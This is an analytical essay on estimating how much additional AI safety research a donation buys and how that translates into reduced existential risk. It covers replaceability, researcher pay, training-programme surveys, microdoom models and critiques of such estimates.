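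The same report describes a $66,000 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the AI-safety field, to pay stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time people. The likely holder of the full-time post was a volunteer who was already working on these projects full-time and wanted to be paid. If this volunteer took the post and would otherwise have continued unpaid for the whole year, the grant added only the remaining quarter of a post, and *a* was 0.2. If the volunteer would have run out of savings after three months, the grant added a full year of work, and *a* was 0.8. It would help a donor to ask how long such a person can afford to continue unpaid.

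### The pay gap

FAR.AI advertises posts for research scientists at $120,000 to $190,000 a year, depending on experience and location. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay in the alternatives: about $50,000 for a postdoc, around $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the most sought-after. The estimate for most lab researchers comes from a website that collects pay figures for OpenAI staff, and the one for the most sought-after comes from news reports. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, which is enough each year to pay more than 300 FAR.AI scientists at the top of the range.

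A job at FAR.AI is therefore a large pay rise for a postdoc, but a pay cut of more than 80% for someone with a typical offer from a frontier lab. The average candidate's pay cut is probably much smaller, because many good candidates for a nonprofit couldn't get a frontier lab offer, and those who could might get one below the average.

Sanders and Schneier report that researchers will accept about 20% less pay for an industry job that allows them to publish than for a comparable job that forbids it. A 20% cut to a $1 million salary leaves $800,000, still more than four times FAR.AI's top salary. People who turn down that much money must care a great deal about the mission, distrust the labs, or have some other strong reason.

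The gap therefore selects for applicants who believe in the work, which is useful when the results are hard to measure. It also selects for people who have savings or no children. It discourages anyone who is unsure whether the research matters, so an organisation that relies on belief alone may end up with too few sceptics.

Modestly higher salaries won't attract many people with typical lab offers. If FAR.AI raised a $190,000 salary to $250,000, it would close about 7% of the gap with a $1 million offer. The raise might still persuade someone who was nearly willing to come, but an organisation would find it hard to pay one newcomer more than everyone else. If ten existing researchers each received the same $60,000 raise, the new hire would cost the organisation $600,000 a year in addition to their own salary. It might do better to recruit people whose alternative is a university job.

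The pay gap also exaggerates the difference in ability. Epoch AI explains this with the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea that a small difference in ability can justify a large difference in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace that person. A frontier lab has nearly a billion users and limited computing for experiments, so it will pay a lot for someone with slightly better judgement about which experiments to run. A nonprofit that loses a candidate to a $30 million offer hasn't necessarily lost someone 200 times as good as the next applicant.

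### Whether accepting lower pay is a donation

In another Less Wrong discussion, a participant called Johnicholas claimed that people who accept funding to help the world help it only to the extent that they are underpaid. On this view, drawing a full salary from a nonprofit is no more generous than drawing one from a company. Others objected that a well-paid researcher could still do a lot of good if the salary came from a source that would otherwise have wasted it.

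The objection is right about impact. If a $200,000 salary buys research worth more than the best alternative use of the money, the researcher's work does good, however comfortable they are. Johnicholas was closer to the truth about generosity. Apart from tax, someone who works for nothing is in the same position as someone who takes the salary and donates it back.

This implicit donation is easy to overstate because it can be much smaller than the researcher's pay cut. Suppose a researcher turns down $1 million at a lab and takes $190,000 at a nonprofit that would have paid up to $300,000 for the same work. The researcher has given up $810,000, but the nonprofit has saved only $110,000. The other $700,000 is part of the researcher's sacrifice, but it was never going to reach a charity, and the donor gains from it only because the researcher is available to hire.

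Paying staff less can also leave an organisation worse off. When readers questioned Luke Muehlhauser's $48,000 salary for running the Singularity Institute, he answered that he worked 60 hours a week, which came to $15.38 an hour. He would have quit if the institute had paid him less. He also lost working time because he couldn't afford taxis. A trip to the eye doctor took an hour and a half each way by bus. At $15.38 an hour, those three hours cost the institute only $46, which may be less than the taxi fare, so his argument depends on his time being worth much more to the institute than it paid him. That may well have been true, since few people could have done his job.

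Some people take highly paid jobs in order to give money away, and donors who help a nonprofit hire them can overlook the loss of those donations. If a lab employee donates $290,000 a year, enough for one researcher-year at MIRI's average cost, and stops when a nonprofit hires them, the field gains their research but loses the research their donations would have funded. The move achieves very little unless the new recruit is the better researcher or their donations would have displaced other donors' gifts.

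### Where grantees and trainees go

What people do after their funding ends is some evidence of what they would have done without it. A $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to Logan Smith led to research on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on this method, although the report gives no number.

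Anthropic may have hired these people because the grants gave them time to prove themselves, in which case the grants produced safety researchers whom a company now pays. Or they may have been so promising that Anthropic would have hired them anyway, and the grants paid for a few months of work at most. Anthropic published similar research at around the same time, which suggests that the field would soon have had the method without the grants. A senior figure in technical safety who commented on a draft of the report thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable than the independent one. Zhang found this plausible but was not fully convinced.

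The fund raised its standard for such grants because other funders and employers had become keener on this kind of research, partly thanks to the fund's own grantees. A grant adds less research when researchers can more easily find other funding or jobs to do the same work.

Training programmes have larger samples. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person reported working on AI capabilities.

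The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. A 46% response rate implies that about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not answer. If none of them did alignment work, the true share would be 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People with good news are more likely to answer surveys from the programme that trained them, so the true share is probably below 78%, though far above 36%. The figure for capabilities work is even less reliable. Two more alumni in such jobs answered too late to be counted, and a member of MATS, using data that track careers over time, has put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, compared with 56 to 1 in the survey.

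Independent research is also an ambiguous outcome, because many independent researchers presumably live on grants and so count as having careers in the field only as long as donors keep paying. In a later follow-up, MATS found that 61% of the scholars who had stayed for an extension of the spring 2024 programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 33% were doing independent research at the time. The extension had only 36 scholars. One respondent to the 2024 survey had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

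When the 2024 survey asked about publications, 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a one-in-four chance and "probably" means three in four, the programme caused between 20% and 59% of the publications, depending on how many people chose each word. Another 10% said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months. One respondent said that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme.

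The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without it. The stipend did not affect whether those people attended, although it may have saved them from working in the evenings. They were answering after the programme had gone well for them, and some might have hesitated beforehand. The question also concerned only the stipend, not the programme as a whole. Most alumni valued the mentors and other participants more than anything else, and without donations there would have been no programme in which to meet them.

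A larger survey by MATS in 2025 has similar problems. It collected 123 responses, and MATS warned that the respondents were "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". Its figures for work at frontier labs are too inconsistent to use, since in one cohort every respondent counted as working both at a lab and at an AI-safety organisation. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to the total amount of good research. A stronger résumé or a reference helps employers pick the right person, but otherwise it may only help one applicant get a job that someone else would have filled.

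Other programmes provide rougher checks. One AI-safety course had 342 participants, of whom 18 were already working in the field when they were accepted. The organisers later judged, from online searches and a survey, that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety. The increase of 105 is large, but many participants would have found another way into the field, because they already wanted to enter it and it was growing quickly. In a separate count of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, an estimated 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The person who made the count described it as directional, and it can't show where these people would otherwise have gone.

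*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a funder's team, argues that capacity-building programmes reliably change careers in large ways, citing anecdotes and the team's own larger surveys. The team anticipated the objection that careers are too chaotic for anyone to influence. The evidence counts against it, but can't be used to estimate precisely how much the programmes achieve.

A much better test would be for MATS to compare what the last applicants to get an offer and the first to miss out were doing two years later. For its summer 2026 programme, about 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers after mentors ranked the finalists. The applicants just above and below the cut-off must have been very similar, so MATS could use the comparison to estimate how many of its alumni would have become safety researchers without it. The comparison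 would miss any benefit to the best applicants, but a donor considering funding one more place should care most about the applicants near the cut-off.

When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it turned away were already proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. Kidd made an informed guess that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with other researchers, and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If so, many would still spend time on safety research, but they would learn more slowly and give up more often.

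### Who fills the empty post

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have filled the same post and done similar work. It is usually considered by job applicants who want to know what would happen if they turned down an offer, whereas a donor needs to know what would happen if the post didn't exist. A person who takes the post leaves another job, which somebody else may fill, so the donor has to trace who would fill each vacancy.

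Suppose a nonprofit uses a gift to create a new post and hires Ann from a lab's safety team. The lab replaces her with Ben from a university, and the university replaces him with Carla, who was writing accounting software. The numbers are in invented units of useful safety research per year.

| Post | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| New nonprofit post | – | Ann, 8 |
| Lab safety post | Ann, 6 | Ben, 5 |
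| University post | Ben, 2 | Carla, 1.5 |
| Accounting software | Carla, 0 | someone else, 0 |
| **Total** | 8 | 14.5 |

The gift adds 6.5 units. A donor who counted only the value of Ann's new job would have estimated 8, and one who also subtracted the value of her old job would have estimated 2. More than two thirds of the gain comes from Ben and Carla, whom the donor doesn't pay.

The chain can also stop early. If the lab leaves Ann's post empty, Ben and Carla stay where they are, the total is 10, and the gift adds only 2 units. Senior posts are more likely to stay empty, because experienced supervisors are the field's scarcest staff. A grant that lets one safety organisation outbid another for a research manager may add almost nothing, or do harm if the manager leaves behind a team that nobody else can lead.

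Junior posts are easier to refill than senior ones because training programmes turn away so many proficient people. If a junior researcher leaves one post in the field for a newly funded one, the old post will probably go to someone who would otherwise have left the field. Each new junior post therefore adds close to one person, but that person is the last candidate to be hired. A donor should count this extra recruit's work, not that of the stronger researcher who took the new post.

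Epoch AI's discussion of superstars shows when a replacement is a poor substitute. If a lab can run ten large experiments, an excellent researcher might get insights from three and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help much, because they would all get insights from the same two experiments. For a project that depends on rare judgement, losing the best candidate can matter even if the second-best is available. Most safety research probably isn't like this, since a second researcher can usually take on a different question.

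### When the outside option does harm

A gift can do more good than the research it funds if it also keeps someone out of harmful work. Suppose a researcher would otherwise spend 2,000 hours a year making AI more capable, and each of those hours does a tenth as much harm as a funded hour of safety research does good. The gift adds 2,000 hours of safety research and prevents harm equivalent to losing another 200 hours, so *a* is 1.1.

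The second part is smaller if the company can replace the researcher, and a company that pays $1 million usually can. If the replacement does 90% as much of the same work, the gift prevents only 20 hours' worth of harm, and *a* is 1.01. The second part is therefore small for ordinary engineers. It could be large for a researcher whose judgement the company can't replace, but that person may have an offer in the tens of millions of dollars and is very unlikely to leave for a donor-funded salary.

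The same reasoning applies in reverse to a programme that trains people who then go into capabilities work. A defence of MATS uses invented numbers to show why this may be acceptable. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

A donor should care about whether 500 extra safety researchers do more good than 500 extra capabilities researchers do harm, not about the ratio. They plausibly do, because safety is the smaller field and has more obvious work left to do, but this doesn't follow from the ratio. It also matters how many of the 500 capabilities researchers would have gone into that work anyway. If all of them would have, training them did harm only if it made them better at it. One MATS alumnus believed that the programme had led them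 into technical research and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

### Whether safety work inside a lab is a good alternative

The value of *q* for lab safety work is the hardest to settle, and people who know the labs well disagree about whether it is positive. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, argued that people who prioritise safety should leave these companies. He wrote that safety efforts there aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because they sometimes conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He had once minimised the dangers of his own work, and he suspected that others were now doing the same. If safety staff mainly help a company release its next model sooner, each hour of their work could do harm, and *q* would be negative.

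Bengio also acknowledged reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. Some research needs the newest models before they are public, and some problems appear only in systems that outsiders can't examine. A safety researcher in the company may also be able to fix a problem directly, whereas an outside researcher has to persuade somebody else to fix it. The sparse autoencoder research modestly favours the labs, if the senior critic was right that Anthropic's version was much more useful.

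People who stay at an AI company can also warn publicly about the risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe. Because they still work there, their warning is hard to dismiss as a grudge. But Coxon described many colleagues as almost resigned to the race and trying only to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

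Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR around the same time. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The worry about less conscientious replacements is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how much less careful the replacement would be. If the replacement is nearly as careful, the departure does little harm, and the nonprofit gains a researcher with rare experience. If the replacement is much worse, or the company doesn't refill the post, the loss could exceed the gain. Bengio's appeal is harder to judge because it is addressed to everyone at once. When a donor helps one safety researcher leave, the company can choose a replacement from a long list of applicants.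 If all its safety researchers left, the company might struggle to replace them, and nobody knows whether it would then slow down or carry on with less care.

The answer also depends on the kind of work. Benton went to METR because he thinks the public won't support restraint while only the companies can see how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is becoming. An Anthropic employee can't provide an independent check on Anthropic, however good their research is, so *q* is close to zero for this kind of work, and nearly all the hours in a donor-funded post are additional. For technical research that a lab would publish anyway, *q* could be close to 1 or above it. If better access to models made a lab hour worth 1.5 nonprofit hours, *a* would be −0.5, and the donor would have paid to move someone to a place where they achieve less.

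Bengio has a stake in the question too, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and his essay invites lab researchers to join efforts like it. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and Bengio wrote that it lacks time and people. A small donation to LawZero would therefore probably not lead anyone to leave a lab. The same amount might do so at an organisation that has found a willing candidate but can't yet afford the salary.

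## How added research is turned into an estimate of reduced risk

Added researcher-years help only if they make a catastrophe less likely. The usual estimate of how much they help combines four guesses:

**value of a researcher-year = chance of catastrophe × share that more research could remove ÷ researcher-years needed × what is at stake**

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, another 20,000 researcher-years would remove a tenth of that risk, and 8 billion lives are at stake. The research lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, so each researcher-year lowers it by half of one millionth and saves 4,000 lives on average. The $100,000 gift that added 0.09 researcher-years in the earlier example would then save 360. (All of these numbers are invented.)

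Effective altruists call a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe a microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that price 8,000 lives are worth $40 million. The unit also lets people compare projects when they disagree about how many people might live in the future.

### Microdooms averted per career

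The best-known microdoom estimate uses three simple models. All three assume that 350 people work on AI safety and that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

| Model | Assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each addition helps less than the last | 49 |
| Unequal talent | the current 350 lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |
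| Straight line | growing from 350 to 10,000 people lowers it by 10 points | 10 |

In the diminishing-returns model, the total reduction in risk from *N* people is 20% × ln *N* ÷ ln 100,000, so one more person adds about 20% ÷ (*N* × ln 100,000). For *N* = 350, this is just under 50 microdooms. The model also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, which is a lot to credit to such a small field.

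The average of 286 microdooms per person is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. It covers everyone already in the field, including the few who do most of the good, so it is a poor guide to what the next hire would add. The straight-line model divides 10 percentage points by 9,650 extra people, which gives about 10 microdooms each.

All three models give an effect of more than one microdoom per additional career, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they share the assumption that safety research can lower the risk by at least 10 percentage points. If the true figure were 0.01 points, the straight-line model would give 0.01 microdooms per career.

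### A calculation for an early-career researcher

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) uses deliberately sceptical inputs. Hazem, a first-year university student, was deciding between safety research and starting a company to earn money to give away, and wanted to know how much a donor would have to give GiveWell's charities to do as much good as one new researcher.

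| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed each time total research doubles | 5% |
| The field's total research | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| The graduate's output | 1.7 researcher-years, adjusted for quality |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | about 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 |

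The graduate works for only 3.6 years, because Hazem assumes that a career ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He counts each year of a junior's research as 0.3 of an average researcher's year in the first two years and 0.7 in the next two. The total is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

The number of people at stake depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If each generation has 3.3 billion births and a 2% chance of extinction from other causes, about 165 billion people would be born in future. Hazem adds the 8 billion alive today, then halves the total because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent.

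The arithmetic runs as follows:

- Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling.
- At 5% per doubling, this removes about 8 millionths of the risk.
- Since the risk is only 0.75%, the reduction is 0.06 microdooms, or 0.018 after the 30% discount for replaceability.
- Multiplied by 90 billion people, that saves about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each.

Hazem reports $13.6 million, about twice as much, so the spreadsheet behind the post must differ somewhere from the inputs in the text. In a comment, Hazem gave the reduction per doubling as 7% instead of 5%, which would explain part of the gap.

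Hazem then discounts the value of donations to GiveWell's charities, because a successful AGI might soon end poverty anyway. A donated dollar keeps 74% of its value, so it would take $18.4 million in donations to do as much good as the researcher, or $5.1 million a year over the 3.6 years.

The post also contained a much larger error. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem couldn't say where 0.75% came from, and had probably failed to check a number that an AI model supplied. The post now carries a warning that other figures are probably wrong too. It still illustrates what sceptical assumptions imply, and the Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked reasonable.

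### Which input matters most

The result of Hazem's calculation depends most on the chance of catastrophe. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Replacing that with Samotsvety's 25% multiplies the result by 66. Counting 90 billion people instead of the 8 billion now alive multiplies it by 11, and raising the effect of a doubling from 3% to 10% multiplies it by just over three.

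The last range, for the reduction in risk per doubling, is probably far too narrow. Hazem took the idea of a fixed reduction per doubling from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and found no measurement of it. The true figure could be zero or negative. Donors also need this figure more than the other inputs, because the chance of catastrophe and the stakes are the same for any two AI-risk organisations, which differ mainly in how much their research helps.

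The table converts these results to dollars using MIRI's average cost of $290,000 per researcher-year and, for the diminishing-returns model, an assumed career length of ten years. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms.

| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Cost of the career | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, 350 people | 49 | $2.9M | $5.9M |
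| Hazem's published result | 0.038 | $1.04M | $2.8B |
| The same with a 25% risk | 1.3 | $1.04M | $83M |

The published estimates of risk reduction per dollar differ by a factor of more than 400, and correcting one input removes most of the gap. The top row also uses an outdated field size. With Hazem's 2025 figure of 1,100 people, the same curve gives 16 microdooms per career and about $18 million per basis point.

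These figures don't yet account for displacement or weak uses of extra money. A donor who adds those discounts to Hazem's result should not also apply *a*, the share of research that wouldn't have happened anyway, because the 30% already covers much of that adjustment.

Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, started from the whole field instead of one person. He guessed that 300 to 10,000 AI safety researchers, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, had worked for an average of three to seven years and together reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. For example, 2,000 researchers at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion. If they lowered the risk by half a percentage point, each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of reduction would cost $20 million.

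Across all of Sempere's ranges, the cost per basis point of risk reduction runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million. The mean is $94 billion, because research achieved almost nothing in a few simulations, making their costs enormous. A donor with a fixed budget should average the risk reduction per dollar instead of the cost. Sempere's mean risk reduction is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point.

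Sempere wrote the estimate several years before publishing it. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned it, suspected that the field had been smaller, younger and more effective than he assumed, which would lower the cost, but also that each person had cost more, which would raise it. The estimate is also an average for past work, so it may overstate what an additional dollar would achieve.

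### What grantmakers would trade

Grants can be compared without estimating the risk, by asking experienced people which trade-offs they would accept. Scott Alexander did this with readers of his blog who had worked on AI alignment, especially those who had made grants. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that 61 people answered. Alexander dropped 11 of them, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the task.

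Respondents valued everything in units of one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS. The median respondent thought that $1 million given to a good grantmaker was worth eight of these researchers, or $125,000 each. If each researcher averted one microdoom, the cost would be $12.5 million per basis point of risk averted, the same order of magnitude as Sempere's median.

The other median answers imply some surprising exchange rates. Each of these was worth about as much as improving US government policy on AI by five percentage points:

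- $8.1 million for a good grantmaker
- 13 academics working on technical AI safety
- 32.5 people making good explanatory videos
- 93 typical policy staff

One commenter found this extremely implausible, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading labs. Another would have chosen the video makers, partly because they thought the government's competence on AI risk was so low that a 5% improvement would be very little. But Alexander had defined the improvement as a shift in US policy from the middle of the range of possible outcomes to the 55th percentile. The second commenter still preferred the videos after hearing this, because outcomes that close together seemed much the same.

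Alexander warned that answers varied widely around the median of $125,000, and that many respondents were very unsure or found the questions ambiguous. Giving more weight to the people he trusted, or separating technical from policy experience, made no interesting difference. A commenter who analysed the raw data found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds, and that the same was true within outreach and within technical research. The answers therefore reflect real opinions, though these could still be wrong.

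A member of MATS noticed that even Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which suggested that MATS was a bargain. Another commenter objected that the survey had asked about a typical graduate, whereas extra money pays for the marginal one, who is worse. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing, often at somebody else's expense.

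The MATS member replied that nobody ranks all the applicants on one list, because mentors choose by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people. The member added that staff are often surprised by who does well, and that one more place may let a mentor with unusual interests take part. The critic then asked why MATS didn't simply reject its worst participants. That is a fair question, but MATS could do so only if it could identify them in advance.

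The disagreement was small. The MATS member accepted that the marginal person was probably somewhat worse, but calculated that even under a strict ranking, that person would be worth a little under 80% of a typical one. The benefit would then be three to four times the cost instead of four to five. The missing preparation costs could matter more. If recruiting and preparing someone cost other organisations $50,000, the true cost would be about three times what MATS pays.

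### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones counts only the benefits to people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

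How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, Jones shows that the best choice satisfies

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously guesses that this is 0.01, and assumes a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

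The full model gives much higher numbers. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did too little to reduce it.

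The baseline result looks too high. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. If both cover ten years, the baseline justifies no spending, although giving modest weight to one future generation would justify some.

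The case for increasing spending doesn't depend on that baseline. Lowering the risk by one basis point would save, on average, 34,000 of about 340 million Americans, which is worth $340 billion at $10 million a life. Sempere's median estimate of the cost is $27 million, and the research would still be worth funding if the true cost were 1,000 times higher.

### Why underfunding doesn't settle the value of one gift

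Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used Jones's paper to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world spent in 2024, which was just over $100 million. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The lower target, $290 billion, is still about 157 times this year's estimated spending of $1.85 billion.

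A donor can accept all of this and still not know where to give. A project that lowers the risk at $27 million per basis point and one that does so at $270 million both look like bargains next to $340 billion, but the first does ten times as much good per dollar. Sempere gives the example of headphones. He values a good pair at $6,000 or more, but he would be foolish to pay that when he can buy excellent ones for under $500.

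The same confusion affects comparisons with other causes. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, so valuing a life at $10 million would justify spending 2,000 times as much as necessary to save one. Impatient_Longtermist agreed and replied that Jones was addressing governments, which use the $10 million figure for their own citizens. This is right, so Jones's argument is more useful to someone lobbying for a public research budget than to someone choosing a charity.

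Society's ideal budget could also pay for things a small donation can't, such as large government laboratories or the enforcement of new laws. The next $100,000 donated goes to a particular organisation, which may have no manager free to supervise another researcher, or a larger funder may respond by giving that organisation $100,000 less.

### If humanity stays in danger

The highest estimates of a donation's value count everyone who might ever live. If 10<sup>36</sup> people could inhabit the galaxy, a microdoom, meaning a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, is worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges such estimates in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should usually put a lower value on reducing the danger this century, because humanity would probably not survive long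 enough afterwards to enjoy the benefit.

Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ *r* in total, which is five centuries' worth if the risk is 20%. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The benefit is

**(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v**

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If the donor instead removes a fixed number of microdooms, each one is worth less when the risk is higher, because the future it protects is shorter.

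Even if later centuries are more valuable, with value growing in proportion to the number of centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth only half a century. Thorstad finds that the value becomes astronomical again if humanity faces a 20% risk for only a few centuries and is then much safer. The table shows what removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth in that case, in centuries of human life.

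| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. He is not convinced that humanity will end it soon by growing wiser, buying more safety as societies get richer, or settling other planets. Settling Mars, for example, would help against an asteroid but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

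He leaves aside the argument most relevant here, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance if a well-designed system became powerful enough to manage every other risk. Many people who fear AI expect it either to destroy humanity within decades or to make humanity much safer, which would put them near the bottom left of the table. They still need to defend that expectation, since new technology could also keep creating new dangers.

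The estimate also depends on how long a donation's effect lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* rebuilds the model year by year, so that a law repealed after five years no longer counts as protection for a century. In one example, an annual risk of 0.2229% adds up to 20% over a century. Halving the annual risk for five years raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to about 80.4%, while halving it for the whole century raises that chance to about 89%. Donors who count microdooms should therefore say whether they mean a reduction in risk for a few years or a reduction in total risk.

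Thorstad accepts that some work may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. At Sempere's median cost, reducing the risk by one basis point saves, in expectation, 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive for about $33 each, far less than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. At the cost implied by Hazem's uncorrected result, the figure is about $3,500 each, close to GiveWell's. A donor with moderate estimates of the risk and of how much research can reduce it can therefore justify a gift without counting benefits in the distant future, but a donor who shares the superforecasters' view of the risk might need to count them.

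### Guesses multiplied by guesses

A common criticism of all these models is that nobody has measured their most important inputs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on how fast AI should advance, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. No experiment can determine that productivity, because there is only one world to observe.

Multiplying guesses compounds their uncertainty. If four independent inputs could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of about 100. It would be wrong by a factor of 10,000 only if all four were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction. But errors often go in the same direction, since someone enthusiastic about safety research may be too optimistic about several inputs at once.

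Karnofsky's answer to such estimates, as in his criticism of the Singularity Institute, was to weigh them against a prior expectation. Suppose projects typically differ by a factor of ten, and an estimate makes one of them look 1,000 times as good as an ordinary project. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the best guess after combining the two is about four times as good. If it could be wrong only by a factor of ten, the best guess is about 32. (This treats both kinds of error as bell curves on a logarithmic scale.)

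The correction depends on the prior, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about the prior. Someone who thinks AI is unusually dangerous has a reason to expect more from projects that address it than from the average charity.

The models are more useful for finding where people disagree and for comparing similar projects. Estimates for two technical research teams share most of their uncertain inputs, so a donor can leave those out and ask which team's results other researchers use, or how much each team spends per useful paper. Few such comparisons are public. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a forum discussion, suggests some reasons: few people can do the analysis well, criticising colleagues in a small field is unpleasant, and large funders gain little by publishing what they already show their own donors.

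### When safety research does harm

All the calculations so far assume that more research makes the world at least slightly safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Hazem, wrote that the hard part of working on AI is making the effect positive at all. In his view, even useless research does harm because it takes attention from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. In the same discussion, Michael Dickens said he believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell.

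Safety research can speed up the development of more powerful AI because customers want AI that does what they ask. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally injures a child. If researchers fix that fault, the robot is safer, but the company also earns more money and can build a more powerful one sooner. This is especially dangerous if the methods that work on today's systems fail suddenly on more capable ones, because the fixes would have prevented the early accidents that might have made people cautious.

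Suppose that, without the research, a company has a 40% chance of releasing a dangerous system, and a release has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 12%. The research lowers the chance that a release causes a catastrophe to 24%, but it also makes the company more confident, which raises the chance of a release to 60%. The overall risk rises to 14.4%, even though the system is safer. If the company had been 95% likely to release the system anyway, the same research would have lowered the overall risk from 28.5% to at most 24%.

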